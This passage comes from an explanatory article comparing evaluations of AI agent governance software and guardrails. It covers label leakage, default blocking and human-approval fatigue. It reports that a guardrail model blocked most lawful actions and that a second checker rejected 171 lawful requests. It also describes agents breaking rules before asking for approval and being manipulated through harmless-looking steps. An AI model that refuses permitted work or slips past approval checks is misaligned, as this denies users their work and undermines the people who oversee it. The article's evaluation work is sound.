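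A much smaller test is more revealing. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law and gave each a provisional label. They ran several systems, froze the predictions, and then obtained labels from two people who had seen neither the predictions nor the provisional labels. This order prevented them from adjusting a system or prompt to fit the human answers.

The two people agreed with each other on all 150 cases, and VeriWeave agreed with them on 120, or 80%. In the other 30, it flagged the action for review when both people would have allowed it. These appear to be the same 30 cases that were marked for review in the provisional labels. So if Mohsenzadegan and colleagues had scored VeriWeave against their own labels, it would apparently have got 100%. Wang's perfect score may have arisen the same way, and we cannot rule that out from the published totals.

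VeriWeave scored 80%, and so did Open Policy Agent and Cedar, two established rule engines, when running equivalent rules. The language model Gemma 4 31B scored 97.3%. None of the four systems allowed any of the 70 actions that the human labels would have restricted, which gives an upper bound of 4.2% on the rate of such errors if the cases are treated as a random sample. On this test, VeriWeave's decisions were no better than those of ordinary rule engines. Its makers argue that it has other advantages, such as records that let an auditor repeat a past decision exactly.

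The paper describes each of Gemma's four errors, so readers can catch a mistake in its false-review rate. It gives the rate as 2.67%, which counts all four errors, but its formula counts only errors on actions that should have been allowed. Only one of the four errors was of that kind, so the rate should be 0.67%. Readers couldn't find a mistake like this in Wang's results, where the errors appear only as totals.

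### The same action, with and without permission

Outsiders can also test governance software that they did not build. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight guardrail configurations that used models from several developers. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with four versions of the same action, two with valid permission and two without. For example, a refund is allowed while an employee's authority to grant it is active, but forbidden after someone revokes it. Three security experts independently labelled all 200 versions and agreed on 186.

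With this design, a guardrail that always blocks fails half of the cases. The design also exposes a problem that Wang's measures could hide. In one configuration, Qwen3.5-9B prevented all 80 forbidden actions in the test set, but for 58 of them it had not returned a usable decision and the system blocked the action by default. It completed only 10 of the 80 lawful actions. When Jing and colleagues forced the model to answer in a fixed format, it again prevented every forbidden action and completed 71 of the lawful ones.

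The evaluation also used 1,215 access requests from public examples, for which existing policy engines determine the correct answer. The larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrongly approved one request. A second model, added as a check, blocked that request but also rejected 171 lawful requests that the first model had approved. A company that counted only wrong approvals would consider the added check an improvement.

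### A plan without results, and results anyone can rerun

In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) published the design of a test before they had any results. Their software, AgentBound, checks each action against the permissions the owner has delegated, the owner's rules of conduct, and the website's description of what the action does. It then applies the strictest of the three results. Each scenario in their benchmark, AgentBound-Bench, will be labeled with the correct decision and the check that should determine it.

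The plan names its measures in advance, including the share of forbidden actions that are not blocked, and lists four versions of the system to compare. Critics can therefore object to these choices before the results are known. But the plan does not fix the scenarios, which Kaul and colleagues intend to release after their first round of testing. Until then, they could drop any that their software gets wrong. Publishing a hash of the scenarios beforehand would prevent this.

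By contrast, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) released everything from their study, *Read and Ignore*. Their work shows what full disclosure makes possible, although they tested agents rather than governance software. They gave ten language models the records of four invented public services, such as a city's participatory budget, and mostly vague instructions, for example "Do what you want." In these open-ended runs, the agents read the records 96.9% of the time but produced a document or set themselves a task only 18.7% of the time.

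The 2,400 runs cost about $120 in total, and testing one model on one scenario costs about $3. The release includes the scenarios, the code and a log of every run, so a sceptic can recalculate any number or run the test again, though the results may not be reproducible if a model is no longer available. Kozachek and Srivastava repeated part of the test themselves. Nine of the ten models behaved mostly as before, but the provider they used no longer offered Claude Sonnet 4, so they had to use Claude Sonnet 4.5. 40% of the newer model's runs ended with a document that contradicted the records, compared with 13% of the older model's.

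They also found that small changes in wording had large effects, which a reader could not have discovered from the totals alone. They told Llama 3.1 8B in four different ways that it was free to choose or had no task, and it produced something in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording and the scenario.

| Evaluation | What it tests | Source of the correct answers | What outsiders can get |
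|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Wang's own software | An internal benchmark | Totals |
| Mohsenzadegan and colleagues | Their own software and its rivals | A program, and two independent people for 150 cases | Code, cases and labels |
| Jing and colleagues | Guardrails built on other developers' models | Three security experts and existing policy engines | Cases and labels |
| Kaul and colleagues | Their own software | To be set for each scenario | The design |
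| Kozachek and Srivastava | Agents without governance software | The scenarios' own records | Everything |

### People, attackers and real work

None of the four tests of governance software measures what happens when a person is asked for approval, although Wang's system sends 29% of its traces to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems that ask people for approval while an agent is running. If a tired employee approves every request, "require approval" has the same effect as "allow", and the software's perfect score means much less.

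*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains why approval can fail even with careful reviewers. A large group of agents can produce more requests than people can properly read. An agent may also have broken a rule before it asks for approval, or someone may manipulate it into a series of steps that each look harmless. To test for this, researchers would have to give real reviewers a realistic number of requests, including some they should refuse.

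The tests also include no attackers who can adapt. VeriWeave's 60,000 cases include forged signatures, outdated evidence and many irrelevant documents, and the software allowed none of the attacks. But its makers wrote both the attacks and the defences. A real attacker would study the software and keep trying until something worked. Withholding thresholds, as Wang does, would slow such an attacker, but the published results do not show by how much.

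None of these tests follows the software over months of use, as agents, rules and staff change. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, classified 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems, and found that only 14 were mainly about whether a system stays valid over time. One danger is that an approval is correct when someone gives it but out of date by the time the agent acts. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a remedy and illustrates it with a scripted replay of 42 cases.

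A buyer can do some of this testing privately. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend starting in "shadow mode", in which the software makes decisions about real actions but does not enforce them. The buyer's staff could then label a random sample of those actions without seeing the software's decisions. The vendor would not have seen these cases, and the statistical bounds would apply because the sample is random. If the sample contained 300 actions that staff would have restricted, and the software had allowed none of them, the buyer could be 95% confident that the software wrongly allows at most 1% of such actions. But if only 1 in 100 actions needs restricting, staff would have to label about 30,000 to find 300, so invented scenarios will probably remain the cheaper way to test for rare dangers.
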